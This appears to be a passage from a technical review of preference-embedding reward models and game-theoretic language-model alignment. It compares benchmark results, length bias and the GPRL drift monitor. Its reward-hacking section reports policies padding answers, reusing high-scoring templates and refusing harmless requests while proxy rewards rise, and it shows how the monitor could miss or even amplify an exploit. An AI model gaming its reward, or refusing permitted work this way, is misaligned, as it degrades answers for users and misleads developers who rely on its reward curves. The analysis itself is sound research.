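The first round uses a purely scalar reward, and even in the last round the GPM score has only about a quarter of the reward's weight. Its weight would take 100 rounds to reach 0.9. When Huang and colleagues compared schedules, positive values of $\lambda$ up to 1 did better than constant weights, and negative values did worse. These results could mean that a policy should learn cycles late, as they conclude. The results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the reward head gives the more useful signal and the cyclic part adds little. Running all three rounds with the third round's weights would help to show which explanation is right.

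### Is the equilibrium a good target?

Social choice theorists call the von Neumann winner the maximal lottery, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) traces it to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the strongest case for it as a goal of alignment. Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-20th century that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one meets a short list of reasonable conditions. *Jackpot!* argues, citing Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, that if the rule may use chance, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets the corresponding conditions.

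Clone consistency is one of two properties of the lottery that matter especially for language models. It means that adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the group's total probability. This matters because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. If nine of eleven candidate responses are paraphrases of A, a rule based on average scores favours whatever beats A, but the lottery treats the paraphrases as one option.

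The equilibrium is also Smith consistent, meaning it only writes responses in the Smith set, the smallest group in which every member beats every response outside it. The set contains just the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the responses in the top cycle. Even when there is a cycle, the equilibrium won't write gibberish, because gibberish loses to every response in the set. Suppose the equilibrium did sometimes write responses from outside the set. A policy that wrote only the equilibrium's responses from inside the set, in the same proportions, would break even against those and beat the rest. It would then win more than half the time, which is impossible against an equilibrium.

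This argument relies only on the sign of each preference and skew-symmetry, so it covers both SPPO's and GPO's payoffs. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) derives the exact conditions on the payoff and finds them broad. It also notes that several current preference models don't guarantee the antisymmetry that Smith consistency requires. A GPM is antisymmetric by construction, which is an advantage over a pair-input model that reads each pair in only one order.

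These properties hold at the exact equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. With the penalty, every response that the reference model could generate keeps some probability.

The equilibrium is also open to objection as a target. If 51% of people prefer A to B and these are the only responses, the equilibrium policy always writes A, and the other 49% never get the answer they prefer. The diversity that Munos and colleagues praise appears only when preferences form a cycle. An alternative target is a policy that matches people's preferences exactly, writing A 51% of the time, but *Fundamental Limits* proves that no game with a smooth payoff can produce such a match. Ordinary RLHF does produce it in this example if $\beta=1$ and the reference model writes both responses equally often.

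The equilibrium can also depend heavily on small differences. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses the equilibrium to rank models, shows that it can shift markedly even when every majority keeps its direction. Suppose that 51% prefer A to B, 51% prefer B to C, and 51% prefer C to A. Each response then has a probability of one third. If the share preferring A to B rises to 55%, C's probability rises to 71%. If instead the share preferring C to A falls from 51% to 49%, A beats both B and C, and its probability becomes 100%.

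Munos and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the equilibrium is less sensitive than a scalar reward, because their example has majorities of about two-thirds, where a shift of one or two percentage points hardly matters. Xu and colleagues found that cycles in AI judgments were most common among chat models of similar quality, where majorities are likely to be narrow. In such cycles, the noise in a few hundred votes would be enough to determine which response the policy writes.

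## Do language models trained this way come out better?

Zhang et al., Huang et al. and Umer et al. each trained policies with preference embeddings and compared them with policies trained on Bradley-Terry rewards. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict is due to the length of the answers.

All three teams use AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. They report both the raw win rate and the length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. With the benchmark's 805 prompts, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between two policies is similar or slightly larger. Neither standard error includes variation between training runs.

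All three papers give average answer lengths in tokens, but the figures are probably in characters. Umer and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens during training, yet report an average of 1,600.

### More wins, longer answers

Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 23.07% and an average answer length of 1,959. They trained it for three rounds with SPPO, which averages win probabilities, or their own GPO, which averages preference scores. The preference model was a Bradley-Terry (BT) model or a GPM, built on Gemma-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. The results after the third round, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, were as follows.

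| Preference model's base, training method | Raw win rate, BT | Raw win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, BT | Length-controlled, GPM | Length, BT | Length, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, SPPO | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| Gemma-2B, GPO | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SPPO | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPO | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

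The GPM has the higher raw win rate in all four settings, and Zhang and colleagues base their claim of improvement on this measure. Its length-controlled win rate is lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Any one of these gaps could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for four in the same direction. When GPT-4o-mini judged the policies instead, the GPM again had the higher raw rate and the lower length-controlled rate in every setting.

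Training helped far more than the choice of preference model did. Every policy in the table scored 13 to 20 length-controlled points higher than the starting model.

The GPM's disadvantage also grew during training. After one round, its length-controlled rate was within 1.3 points of the BT rate in every setting, and ahead in two. By the third round, it was behind in every setting. This could happen if the policy were gradually learning to exploit a preference for length, but other kinds of over-training would produce the same pattern.

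Zhang and colleagues' claim that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO holds for the Gemma-2B preference models, but with the Llama models GPO is behind on both win rates after three rounds.

### Fuller answers or padding?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a GPM may be better at recognising comprehensive answers, which are helpful, detailed and well written at the same time. A policy trained on its scores would then write longer answers because they are better, and the length correction would penalise it unfairly. This objection is reasonable because the correction doesn't distinguish answers that won because of their length from those that won because they had more useful content, so it may remove part of a real gain.

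The other explanation is that the GPM rewards length itself, more than the BT model does, and that the policy has learned to pad its answers. The last row of the table is the best evidence for this. Between the second and third rounds, the length of the GPM policy's answers grew from 2,115 to 3,249, while its raw win rate, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, fell slightly from 42.80% to 41.54%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives answers in 80 two-turn conversations a score out of 10, this policy scored 7.54, compared with 8.26 for the corresponding BT policy and 8.03 for the untrained model.

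With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, however, the same policy's raw win rate rose from 60.37% to 67.48% over that round, so whether the extra length improved the answers depends on the judge. Outside this one setting, MT-Bench doesn't help much either, because the final GPM and BT scores differ by at most 0.13. Having people compare the two policies' answers would be a more direct test, but Zhang and colleagues report no human evaluation.

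The researchers tried a length-normalised version of GPO. It divides the change in a response's log-probability by the response's length, so the regression target applies to the average change per token rather than the total change across the response. The comparison below covers one round of training with Gemma-2B preference models and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Training | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
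|---|---|---|---|
| GPO, BT | 53.15 | 49.94 | 1,929 |
| GPO, GPM | 55.66 | 57.12 | 2,102 |
| Length-normalised GPO, BT | 45.51 | 43.38 | 1,951 |
| Length-normalised GPO, GPM | 45.55 | 48.31 | 2,112 |

After one round of ordinary GPO, the GPM's length-controlled win rate was 2.5 points higher than the BT rate. Normalisation reduced that lead to 0.04 points, lowered every win rate by 7 to 10 points and didn't shorten the answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the remaining lead that normalisation can help, but the lead was larger without it. The answers may not have become shorter because normalisation doesn't lower the score of a long answer. If the preference model favours length, training still rewards the policy for writing more.

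### A second team's runs

Huang and colleagues trained new BT models and GPMs to compare with their hybrid model, HRC, which adds a scalar reward to a GPM score. Their policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct according to most of their tables, though it is labeled Llama 3 in one. They trained it for three rounds with SPPO and also tested HRC with their own schedule, which starts with the scalar reward and phases in the GPM score.

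GPT-4o-mini was the judge for AlpacaEval. The evaluation also included Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo compares the policy's answers with those of an early GPT-4. These are the results after three rounds.

| Preference model's base | Preference model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained policy | 33.13 | 35.26 | 2,106 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
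| Gemma-2B | BT | 40.08 | 41.78 | 2,049 | 40.9 | 8.08 |
| Gemma-2B | GPM | 40.25 | 43.16 | 2,168 | 42.1 | 7.70 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC | 43.00 | 46.99 | 2,191 | 43.6 | 8.11 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC with schedule | 44.75 | 46.93 | 2,111 | 46.8 | 8.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BT | 40.56 | 43.97 | 2,165 | 43.7 | 7.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM | 41.14 | 45.36 | 2,210 | 41.2 | 7.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC | 40.62 | 46.30 | 2,245 | 44.6 | 8.21 |
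| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC with schedule | 41.90 | 44.79 | 2,171 | 44.7 | 7.86 |

Here the GPM's length-controlled rate matches the BT rate, whereas it was 3 to 4 points lower in the first team's SPPO runs. The gap in answer length also shrank, from about 20% to between 2% and 6%, so longer answers may explain the GPM's earlier deficit. The change of judge doesn't explain the difference, because the first team's GPM policies also trailed when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The two teams used different versions of the training data and treated the BT model's temperature differently, and either difference might have affected the results. On Arena-Hard, the GPM is ahead of BT with one base model and behind with the other.

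The GPM looks worse on MT-Bench. Across both teams, three of the six final policies trained with a GPM scored between 7.5 and 7.7, while no BT policy scored below 7.99. But the benchmark is small and its scores are unstable. For GPO with 8-billion-parameter preference models, Umer and colleagues report 8.03 with a GPM and 7.87 with BT, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that BT scored higher.

HRC looks more promising. With Gemma-2B as the base, the scheduled version beats BT by 4.7 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 5.9 on Arena-Hard, which is probably more than the choice of prompts would produce. With Llama-3.1-8B, the leads shrink to 1.3 and 1.0 points, which could easily be noise. Higher accuracy again fails to predict a better policy. The Llama-based HRC models score about 71 on RewardBench 2, compared with 57 for the Gemma-based ones, yet the scheduled policy trained on Gemma's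 scores does better on all three benchmarks.

The schedule's own contribution is hard to assess. With the Llama-based HRC, it raises the length-controlled rate by 1.3 points compared with constant weights, but lowers the raw rate by 1.5 and shortens the answers by 3%. Huang and colleagues tried nine settings of the schedule on this preference model, and the one they use had the highest length-controlled rate on the same benchmark. They attribute HRC's gains to better answers and describe the GPM's longer answers as a sign of reward hacking, but training with HRC without the schedule produced even longer ones.

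They did more than the other teams to check their judge. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini ranked the Llama-trained policies in the same order as GPT-4o-mini, with scheduled HRC ahead of BT by 0.9 points under GPT-4.1 and 3.1 under GPT-5-mini. The ranking is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one judge, but this doesn't rule out a lucky training run, because all three judged the same trained policies. A human annotator also compared 500 pairs of answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 442 of them. That is good agreement, but it comes from only one person, who could have shared the judge's preference for length, and the paper doesn't give separate human win rates for BT, GPM and HRC.

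The larger policy was Gemma-2-9B, compressed to four bits per weight. Scheduled HRC raised its length-controlled rate from 38.38% to 52.20%, and BT raised it to 48.79%. This policy wasn't trained with a GPM or with HRC's reward head alone, so the result can't show whether the cyclic part of the score contributed.

### A much larger gain from online training

Umer and colleagues obtained by far the largest gain. Their method, GPRL, normalises the scores from each plane of a GPM separately before adding them. Their main baseline is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard form of online reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. GPRL uses the same procedure with a GPM in place of the BT reward. As in the first team's main results, the starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo.

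| Method | Preference model's base | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BT | Gemma-2B | 39.87 | 38.21 | 1,925 |
| GPRL | Gemma-2B | 51.08 | 45.21 | 1,699 |
| GRPO, BT | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.92 | 40.51 | 1,893 |
| GPRL | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1,600 |

GPRL's length-controlled lead of 14.6 points over the baseline is too large for the choice of prompts to explain. Padding can't explain it either, because GPRL's answers are shorter than the baseline's. But the raw lead is 7.8 points, so nearly half of the length-controlled lead depends on how much the correction rewards shorter answers.

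The other benchmarks show smaller or less certain gains. On WildBench, which uses 1,024 real user requests, GPRL scores 37.98 out of 100, compared with 35.41 for GRPO and 37.05 for SimPO, a relative of DPO. On MT-Bench, GPRL scores 8.33 and GRPO scores 7.69. On the second version of Arena-Hard, every method wins between 0.8% and 1.3% of the time, and a gap of two or three wins over 500 prompts is too small to rank the methods.

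### What produced the gain?

Umer and colleagues also trained policies with parts of the method changed or removed. The table shows results with Llama-based preference models after three passes over the prompts. The drift controller in the table reweights the planes when one begins to dominate.

| Version | Length-controlled | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPRL, three planes | 56.51 | 1,600 |
| Two planes | 51.86 | 1,671 |
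| One plane | 44.21 | 1,738 |
| Three planes, normalised together | 52.34 | 2,104 |
| Three planes, no drift controller | 52.84 | 1,742 |

One plane can already represent a simple cycle, but the one-plane version scores only 2.3 points higher than GRPO with a BT reward. Going from one plane to three adds another 12.3 points, so most of the gain comes with the extra planes rather than from the ability to represent a simple cycle. Using more than three planes didn't help, with four reaching 56.18 and six reaching 55.74.

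The version that normalises all the planes together is more puzzling. Umer and colleagues disabled the prompt gate and gave every plane the same weight. Let $\hat s_l(i)$ be the average score of response $i$ against the rest of its group in plane $l$. Skew-symmetry makes these averages sum to zero over the group, so normalising the planes together only divides them all by a shared standard deviation $\sigma$, and the training signal becomes

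$$\sum_{l=1}^{3}\frac{\hat s_l(i)}{\sigma}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{l=1}^{3}\hat s_l(i).$$

The sum on the right is the GPM's ordinary average score. As long as the drift controller does not change the weights, this version is therefore close to GRPO with that average as a scalar reward. It still beats the BT reward by 10.4 points. Keeping the planes separate, the central idea of GPRL, adds only another 4.2 points.

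That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. SPPO and GPO also train on averages of a GPM's pairwise comparisons, but the GPM had no reliable length-controlled advantage there. On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter GPM is only about one point more accurate than a BT model. Online training may somehow make better use of the GPM's scores, but the baseline may also be weaker than it needed to be. Umer and colleagues report AlpacaEval results for several numbers of planes, group sizes and controller thresholds, but they report no similar search for GRPO with a BT reward. They also write that this baseline peaked before the third pass. They list 43.18% for it in their appendix, perhaps from an earlier pass.

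Stopping earlier would also have reduced the need for the drift controller. Without the controller, the policy reached 55.92% after two passes, almost as high as the headline result, then fell to 47.82% after five. With it, the policy scored 56.47% after five. The controller mainly prevents the decline caused by training for too long, so it doesn't explain the lead over BT.

The GPRL evaluation, like the HRC one, lacks a comparison with a scalar model that has several reward heads. If three heads, each normalised in the same way, matched GPRL, the gain would not require preference embeddings.

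GPRL's lead over other methods is also much smaller on a stronger policy. With Gemma-2-9B it reached 74.31%, which Umer and colleagues compare with a published 72.4% for SimPO using preference labels from ArmoRM, the scalar model that adds up 19 ratings. They also report 58.27% for Llama-3.1-8B and 63.79% for Qwen3-8B, but compare those results only with the same models before GPRL training.

### The benchmark has only one opponent

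We can't tell from the percentages whether HRC or GPRL is better, because changing the judge can move a score by more than any of the gains being compared. The first team's BT policy, trained with GPO and an 8-billion-parameter preference model, scores 40.37% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 62.63% with GPT-4o-mini. Gemma-2-9B without this training scores 38.38% in the compressed version that Huang and colleagues tested, and 51.1% in the published result that Umer and colleagues cite.

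None of the three papers reports repeated training runs for its policies. The policies have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and most start from models released in 2024. In each paper, the developers test their own method, and it comes out ahead on the measure they emphasise. The second set of GPM runs is especially useful because the team that did them had no stake in the GPM winning, and that team found little difference between the GPM and BT.

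AlpacaEval also can't test the main theoretical reason for training against a general preference model. The equilibrium policy's advantage only appears against a variety of opponents, and AlpacaEval has one fixed opponent, against which a scalar reward is enough. Preference cycles seem too rare to explain large gains on this benchmark. Xu and colleagues found low rates of them on the same instructions, though a policy's own samples may be closer in quality and produce more cycles.

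A better test would compare the trained policies directly with one another and report each policy's worst result. Four policies make six pairings, so judging every pair of answers in both orders would take 9,660 verdicts. That is little work compared with training the policies, and it would provide the first direct evidence in these experiments on whether a GPM produces a policy that is harder to beat.

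## Is a vector reward harder to exploit and easier to inspect?

Umer and colleagues report a large benchmark gain for General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL) and also claim that it is safer. They argue that a policy can exploit a single reward more easily than several planes at once, and that the planes give a visible sign when exploitation begins.

### A rising reward can hide falling quality

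A learned reward is a proxy for what people want. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), responses with high proxy rewards really are better early in training. Later, the policy starts producing kinds of responses that the reward model scores less reliably, and the score depends mostly on surface features that used to accompany quality. Reward hacking in the strict sense begins when raising the proxy reward lowers the true quality.

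Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2023, using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell. Where it peaked depended on the size of the proxy reward model, the amount of preference data and the strength of the KL penalty. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the two curves developers usually watch look healthy throughout, because the proxy reward keeps rising and the KL divergence stays within its limit. Only a separate evaluation reveals the decline, and many developers skip it or run it only on the final model.

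*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same pattern in models that handle images as well as text. In one setting with a 2-billion-parameter model, the proxy reward rose while an independent score fell, and the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%. Across several reward designs, hacking was even more common among answers whose proxy reward had improved. Some models learned to refuse harmless requests, and others reused a high-scoring template regardless of the input. Some of these rewards depended only on the outcome, so the problem isn't limited to Bradley-Terry models.

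### What GPRL does with the planes

Umer and colleagues blame the shape of the reward. A scalar combines helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style, and the policy pushes whichever of them moves the number most. GPRL keeps the planes of a General Preference Model (GPM) apart for longer:

1. The policy writes a group of $G=8$ responses to a prompt, and a frozen GPM with three planes embeds them.
2. In each plane $l$, GPRL averages a response's scores against the other seven, $\hat s_l(i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}u_l(i,j)$.
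3. It divides the averages in each plane, which already sum to zero, by their standard deviation $\sigma_l$.
4. It adds up the planes with weights $\lambda_l$ to get the training signal, called the advantage:

$$A(i)=\sum_{l=1}^{3}\lambda_l\,\frac{\hat s_l(i)}{\sigma_l}.$$

Reinforcement learning then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely, under the usual KL penalty.

Suppose the first plane tracks length, the second tracks accuracy, and the third is tied. For a smaller group of four responses, with every weight at 1, the averages might be as follows.

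| Response | Length plane | Accuracy plane | Plain sum | Advantage in GPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.79 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0 |
| D | −0.30 | −0.01 | −0.31 | −1.79 |

The plain sum ranks A, the longest response, first because the length scores vary ten times as much as the accuracy scores. Normalising each plane before summing gives length and accuracy equal weight, and B then ranks first.

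However, normalisation amplifies small errors as well as small real differences. If the 0.03s in the accuracy plane are noise, noise has put B ahead of A. Umer and colleagues suggest that planes beyond the third pick up noise, which normalisation then amplifies.

### The drift monitor

GPRL also tracks how much the responses in a group differ in each plane. Let $\alpha_l(t)$ be plane $l$'s share of the total variance of the averages at training step $t$. The monitor compares the current shares with those at the start:

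$$\mathcal D(t)=\sum_{l}\alpha_l(t)\log\frac{\alpha_l(t)}{\alpha_l(0)}.$$

This drift is zero while the shares keep their starting values. If three planes start with equal shares, the drift reaches the default threshold of 0.2 when one plane's share grows to about 64%.

When drift exceeds the threshold, a controller multiplies each plane's weight by $\sqrt{\alpha_l(0)/\alpha_l(t)}$ and rescales the multipliers to average 1. If one plane's share is 65%, a single step cuts its weight to 0.62 and raises the other two to 1.19. The controller also multiplies the KL penalty by 1.5 at each step, so eight steps raise it from 0.01 to its ceiling of 0.20. Once drift falls below the threshold, both adjustments fade by about 1% per step.

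The monitor measures differences between responses, not how far the policy has gone. While the policy is learning to pad its answers, only some responses are padded, so the length plane's share should grow. Once every response is padded, none beats the others on length, and the share shrinks. If it falls from a third to 5%, drift passes 0.2 again, but now the controller raises the weight of the length plane to 1.82, which would strengthen the exploit it was meant to suppress. The formula allows this, though it may not have happened in the reported runs, where GPRL's answers stayed short.

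A change in the shares can also be legitimate. Training may spread responses out in one plane because the quality it represents matters most for the prompts in use. Umer and colleagues use this to explain why length-controlled win rate was about 4 points lower with a threshold of 0.05 than with 0.2.

The best evidence for the monitor comes from training without the controller. With the 8-billion-parameter GPM, drift rose from 0.04 to 0.27 as the length-controlled win rate fell between the second and fifth passes over the prompts. But by the third pass, the win rate had already fallen 3 points and drift was only 0.11, so an alarm set at 0.2 would have gone off too late to prevent that loss. The decline also shows that separate normalisation alone did not prevent over-training.

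The controller's benefit by the third pass is harder to explain. At the end of that pass, drift in the uncontrolled runs was 0.11 with the larger GPM and 0.18 with the smaller one, both below the threshold, yet the controlled runs scored almost 4 points higher. Even a controller with a threshold of 0.4 scored 2.8 points higher than no controller. Either drift had spiked earlier in training, or much of the gain is variation between runs. The second explanation is plausible because after two passes, with drift at 0.04, the controlled run was 2 points behind the uncontrolled one. Drift measurements for every step would show which explanation is right, but the paper describes its plot of drift over time as a qualitative sketch.

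Umer and colleagues also don't test the two halves of the controller separately. Tightening the KL penalty slows any policy, whether its reward is a scalar or a vector. If most of the benefit comes from the penalty, a scalar method could get it by raising the penalty on a schedule or stopping earlier.

### What Proposition 2 proves

The formal argument for GPRL's resistance to hacking is Proposition 2. It compares a balanced response with an exploiting one that does better in one plane and worse in all the others. Let $H$ be the exploiting response's weighted gain in its one good plane, and $L$ its total weighted loss in the others. Since the advantage is a weighted sum,

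$$A(\text{exploiting})-A(\text{balanced})=H-L.$$

The proposition's assumption that $L>H$ is just a rearrangement of its conclusion that the exploiting response has the lower advantage. It describes when GPRL favours the balanced response, but doesn't show that this is common.

Umer and colleagues add that training always favours the exploiting response under any scalar reward that ranks it higher. That is true, but they are comparing a scalar reward that has already made the mistake with a GPRL that has not. Training favours the balanced response under a scalar reward that ranks that response higher, and GPRL favours the exploiting response when $H>L$.

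They argue that normalisation makes the condition likely to hold because it limits how much one plane can contribute. But the limit is loose. In a group of eight, two responses can differ by up to 4 in a single normalised plane. A response that gains 2.5 in one plane and loses 1 in each of the other two still scores higher overall.

The bigger problem is that padding may make an answer worse in a way that none of the other planes measures, in which case $L$ is zero and the exploit succeeds. All three planes also come from the same hidden state and training labels, so if annotators tended to prefer confident answers, every plane might reward confidence. A policy that learned to sound more confident would then score higher on all three, and the monitor would not detect this if the shares of variance stayed the same.

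Umer and colleagues concede that GPRL can't recover a quality the GPM doesn't represent, and that normalisation will amplify the GPM's biases. They argue, however, that a policy now has to exploit a combination of planes, and that developers can observe an imbalance between them. This is an advantage over a single number, but only for exploits that cause an imbalance.

Rubrics, which also split quality into separate criteria for a language model to check, give further reason for caution. *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes repairing rubrics before training, cites 2026 work in which policies satisfied the literal wording of a rubric while their answers got worse overall, and exploited the judge's biases.

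### Separate scalar rewards can do the same

Within one update, the group of rivals is fixed, so each plane gives each response a single number, and GPRL's advantage is a sum of three normalised scalar rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises and adds ordinary scalar rewards in the same way, then rescales the total across the whole batch. Proposition 2 applies to that method unchanged, and a developer could track the variance shares of its rewards equally well.

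Their example shows why separate normalisation can help. Suppose two responses face two pass-or-fail tests, and one response fails both. Normalising the totals gives advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whether the other response passes one test or both. Normalising each test separately and adding the results gives 1.41 and −1.41 if it passes both, but 0.71 and −0.71 if it passes only one. In five runs that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, separate normalisation led to higher scores for both correctness and format. This supports part of GPRL's design, but separate normalisation doesn't require preference embeddings.

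Liu and colleagues also found a limit that matters for GPRL's argument. If one reward is much easier to raise than the others, the policy often concentrates on it whatever the weights. Their remedy is to count the easy reward only when a response does well enough on the hard one. For example, a response might be rewarded for brevity only if it is correct. GPRL can't easily use this remedy, because a developer would have to know which plane measures correctness. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalisation is still an implicit way of weighting rewards, so conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other.

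GPRL still has two advantages over separate scalar rewards. Its rewards adapt to the responses in the group, which matters if preferences are cyclic. It also learns its planes from ordinary choices between responses, whereas scalar rewards need a rating or a test for each quality.

### Do the planes mean anything?

Zhang and colleagues expect the planes to capture qualities such as helpfulness, and call this "automatic subspace discovery", but they report no test of whether it happens. They plot embeddings only for cycles.

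In a footnote, Umer and colleagues describe their three planes as roughly contrasting helpfulness with verbosity, factual accuracy with fluency, and safety with directness. They don't report how they matched the planes to these labels. They infer from the plateau at three planes that the training data contain only a few facets of quality. The plateau might indicate how many planes are useful, but it doesn't show what each plane represents.

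A single coordinate of a response's vector has no meaning of its own, because rotating every response's vector in a plane by the same angle changes no comparison. Scores depend only on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them.

When planes have equal weights, they can also be mixed with each other. Treat each point $(p,q)$ as a complex number $z=p+iq$, and replace the first two planes with

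$$z'_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z'_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Mixing the planes this way doesn't change the length of any embedding or the total score of any pair, so the mixed model makes the same predictions and has the same training loss. But if one plane had tracked response length and the other accuracy, each new plane would depend on both qualities.

Unlike the total score, GPRL's training signal depends on which version GPRL is given. Suppose the responses in the earlier table have Bradley-Terry embeddings in both planes, where the first coordinate is always the same constant and only the second varies. Mixing then moves the entire score into the first new plane, so GPRL would normalise only the plain sum. A's advantage would change from 0 to 1.23, and B's from 1.79 to 0.59. Two preference models that make the same predictions for every pair would therefore train the policy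 towards different responses.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that normalising rewards separately gives a signal that depends on each reward and not only on their sum. It presents this as an advantage because the signal keeps information about trade-offs. That is an advantage when each reward measures something a developer chose, but with planes of equal weight, part of that information may come from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

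This criticism applies to the reported GPRL runs because they weighted the planes equally. If a gate weights the planes differently, as it can in the models of Zhang and colleagues, mixing them would change the scores, so only rotations within each plane remain free. But that wouldn't show what each plane measures. Another remedy would be to split each group's table of total scores into planes, ordered from strongest to weakest, as Bertrand and colleagues did with games. Mixing the original planes doesn't change that table, so the training signal would no longer depend on the choice of coordinates.

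The planes in GPRL may still be useful, since normalising them separately did better than normalising them together. Perhaps training tends to settle on sensible planes, even though the loss doesn't require it. Researchers could check this in several ways:

- train several GPMs from different random starts and see whether the same planes come back
- change only the length of a response, or only one fact in it, and see which plane's score moves
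- compare each plane's scores with separate human ratings of accuracy, safety and style

A plane labelled "helpfulness" should also rank responses. If it often contains cycles, it isn't measuring how much helpfulness each response has.

### Noise that looks like structure

A model that can represent cycles can also learn ones that arise by chance. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one random vote, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. A scalar model fitted to such a cycle correctly predicts 50% for each pair, while a one-plane GPM can predict with 99.98% probability that the winning response is preferred. On new votes, the GPM's average loss would be 4.3, compared with 0.69 for the scalar model.

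In the other three-quarters of cases, the random votes form a ranking, and a scalar model can overfit that ranking just as badly as the GPM can. The GPM's extra risk is limited to patterns that a ranking can't express.

Such memorising is easiest when a model is trained for many passes on a small dataset, as when Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 passes on constructed cycles. It is less likely in their main training, which made two passes over 80,000 pairs. Systematic errors are a greater concern there, because more data won't average them out. Chawla and colleagues found that language models gave inconsistent answers even about which city has more people. A GPM trained on labels from such a model could learn the inconsistency as if it were a preference.

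*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* proves, roughly, that a cycle in a population's preferences remains a cycle in the embedding unless the embedding's error is large relative to the cycle's margin. Smaller errors can remove cycles with narrow margins, which are also the easiest to confuse with noise.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that overfitting has hurt GPMs much. They scored about as well as scalar models on held-out benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain no cycles, so they can't show whether the cycles GPMs learn are real. A better test would hold out repeated votes on the same triples of responses, then check whether the full GPM predicts those votes better than its ranking part does alone.

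### No score without a rival

Developers can store a scalar reward with each response and use it to discard training examples that score below a cut-off, send doubtful answers to a human reviewer, or plot the average over time. A preference embedding provides no such score until someone chooses what to compare it with.

In the evenly spaced cycle, A has a raw score of 0.87 against B and −0.87 against C, so with a cut-off at zero, A passes if B is the reference and fails if C is. Tracking progress is also awkward, because a policy's average preference score against its own samples is always zero, however good or bad the policy becomes. Comparing each version with the previous one isn't enough, since version 2 can beat version 1, version 3 can beat version 2, and version 1 can still beat version 3.

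The scalar model's advantage is smaller than it looks. Bradley-Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt does not change the loss. A single cut-off for all prompts therefore works only if these constants happen to match. The experiments on reward hacking also show that a rising average reward can be misleading.

A fixed panel of reference responses for each prompt solves most of the practical problem. The GPM can store the panel's average embedding and score any new response against it with a few multiplications. Clearly bad responses should lose to nearly any sensible panel. The choice of panel matters when responses are close or preferences are cyclic, so developers would have to document the panel and keep it unchanged.

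The hybrid model of Huang and colleagues has a reward head that gives each response its own score. They claim that separating the ranking from the cycles makes preferences easier to interpret. But the part of the model meant to capture cycles also captures some of the ranking, so a response with the higher reward could still lose most of its comparisons unless the developer first moves that ranking into the reward.

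Auditing is harder for a similar reason. An auditor can explain a scalar model's ranking of eight responses by examining eight rewards. With a GPM, the auditor may have to explain 28 comparisons, and the reasons for preferring A to B may have little to do with the reasons for preferring A to C. If the system picks the response with the highest average score, adding a ninth response can also change which of the original eight ranks highest.

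Each comparison is at least reproducible. The GPM's score for A over B doesn't depend on their order or on any other response in the group. Once the auditor fixes the rival, the score is also linear in the other response's embedding:

$$u(i\succ j)=\mathbf v_i^{\top}\big(\mathbf R\,\mathbf v_j\big).$$

The bracket works like the output weights of a scalar reward model, so tools that trace a scalar reward through a network's layers could also trace this score, with an adjustment for unit length. The auditor would have to repeat the analysis for each rival that matters.

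## Would it be better to model who disagrees?

Each of Condorcet's three voters has a consistent ranking, so one scalar reward per voter would fit all nine votes. The cycle appears only when a developer pools the votes and discards the record of who cast them. A General Preference Model (GPM) learns the cycle from the pooled votes. The alternative is to learn a separate scalar reward for each person or criterion.

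### What pooling does to a minority

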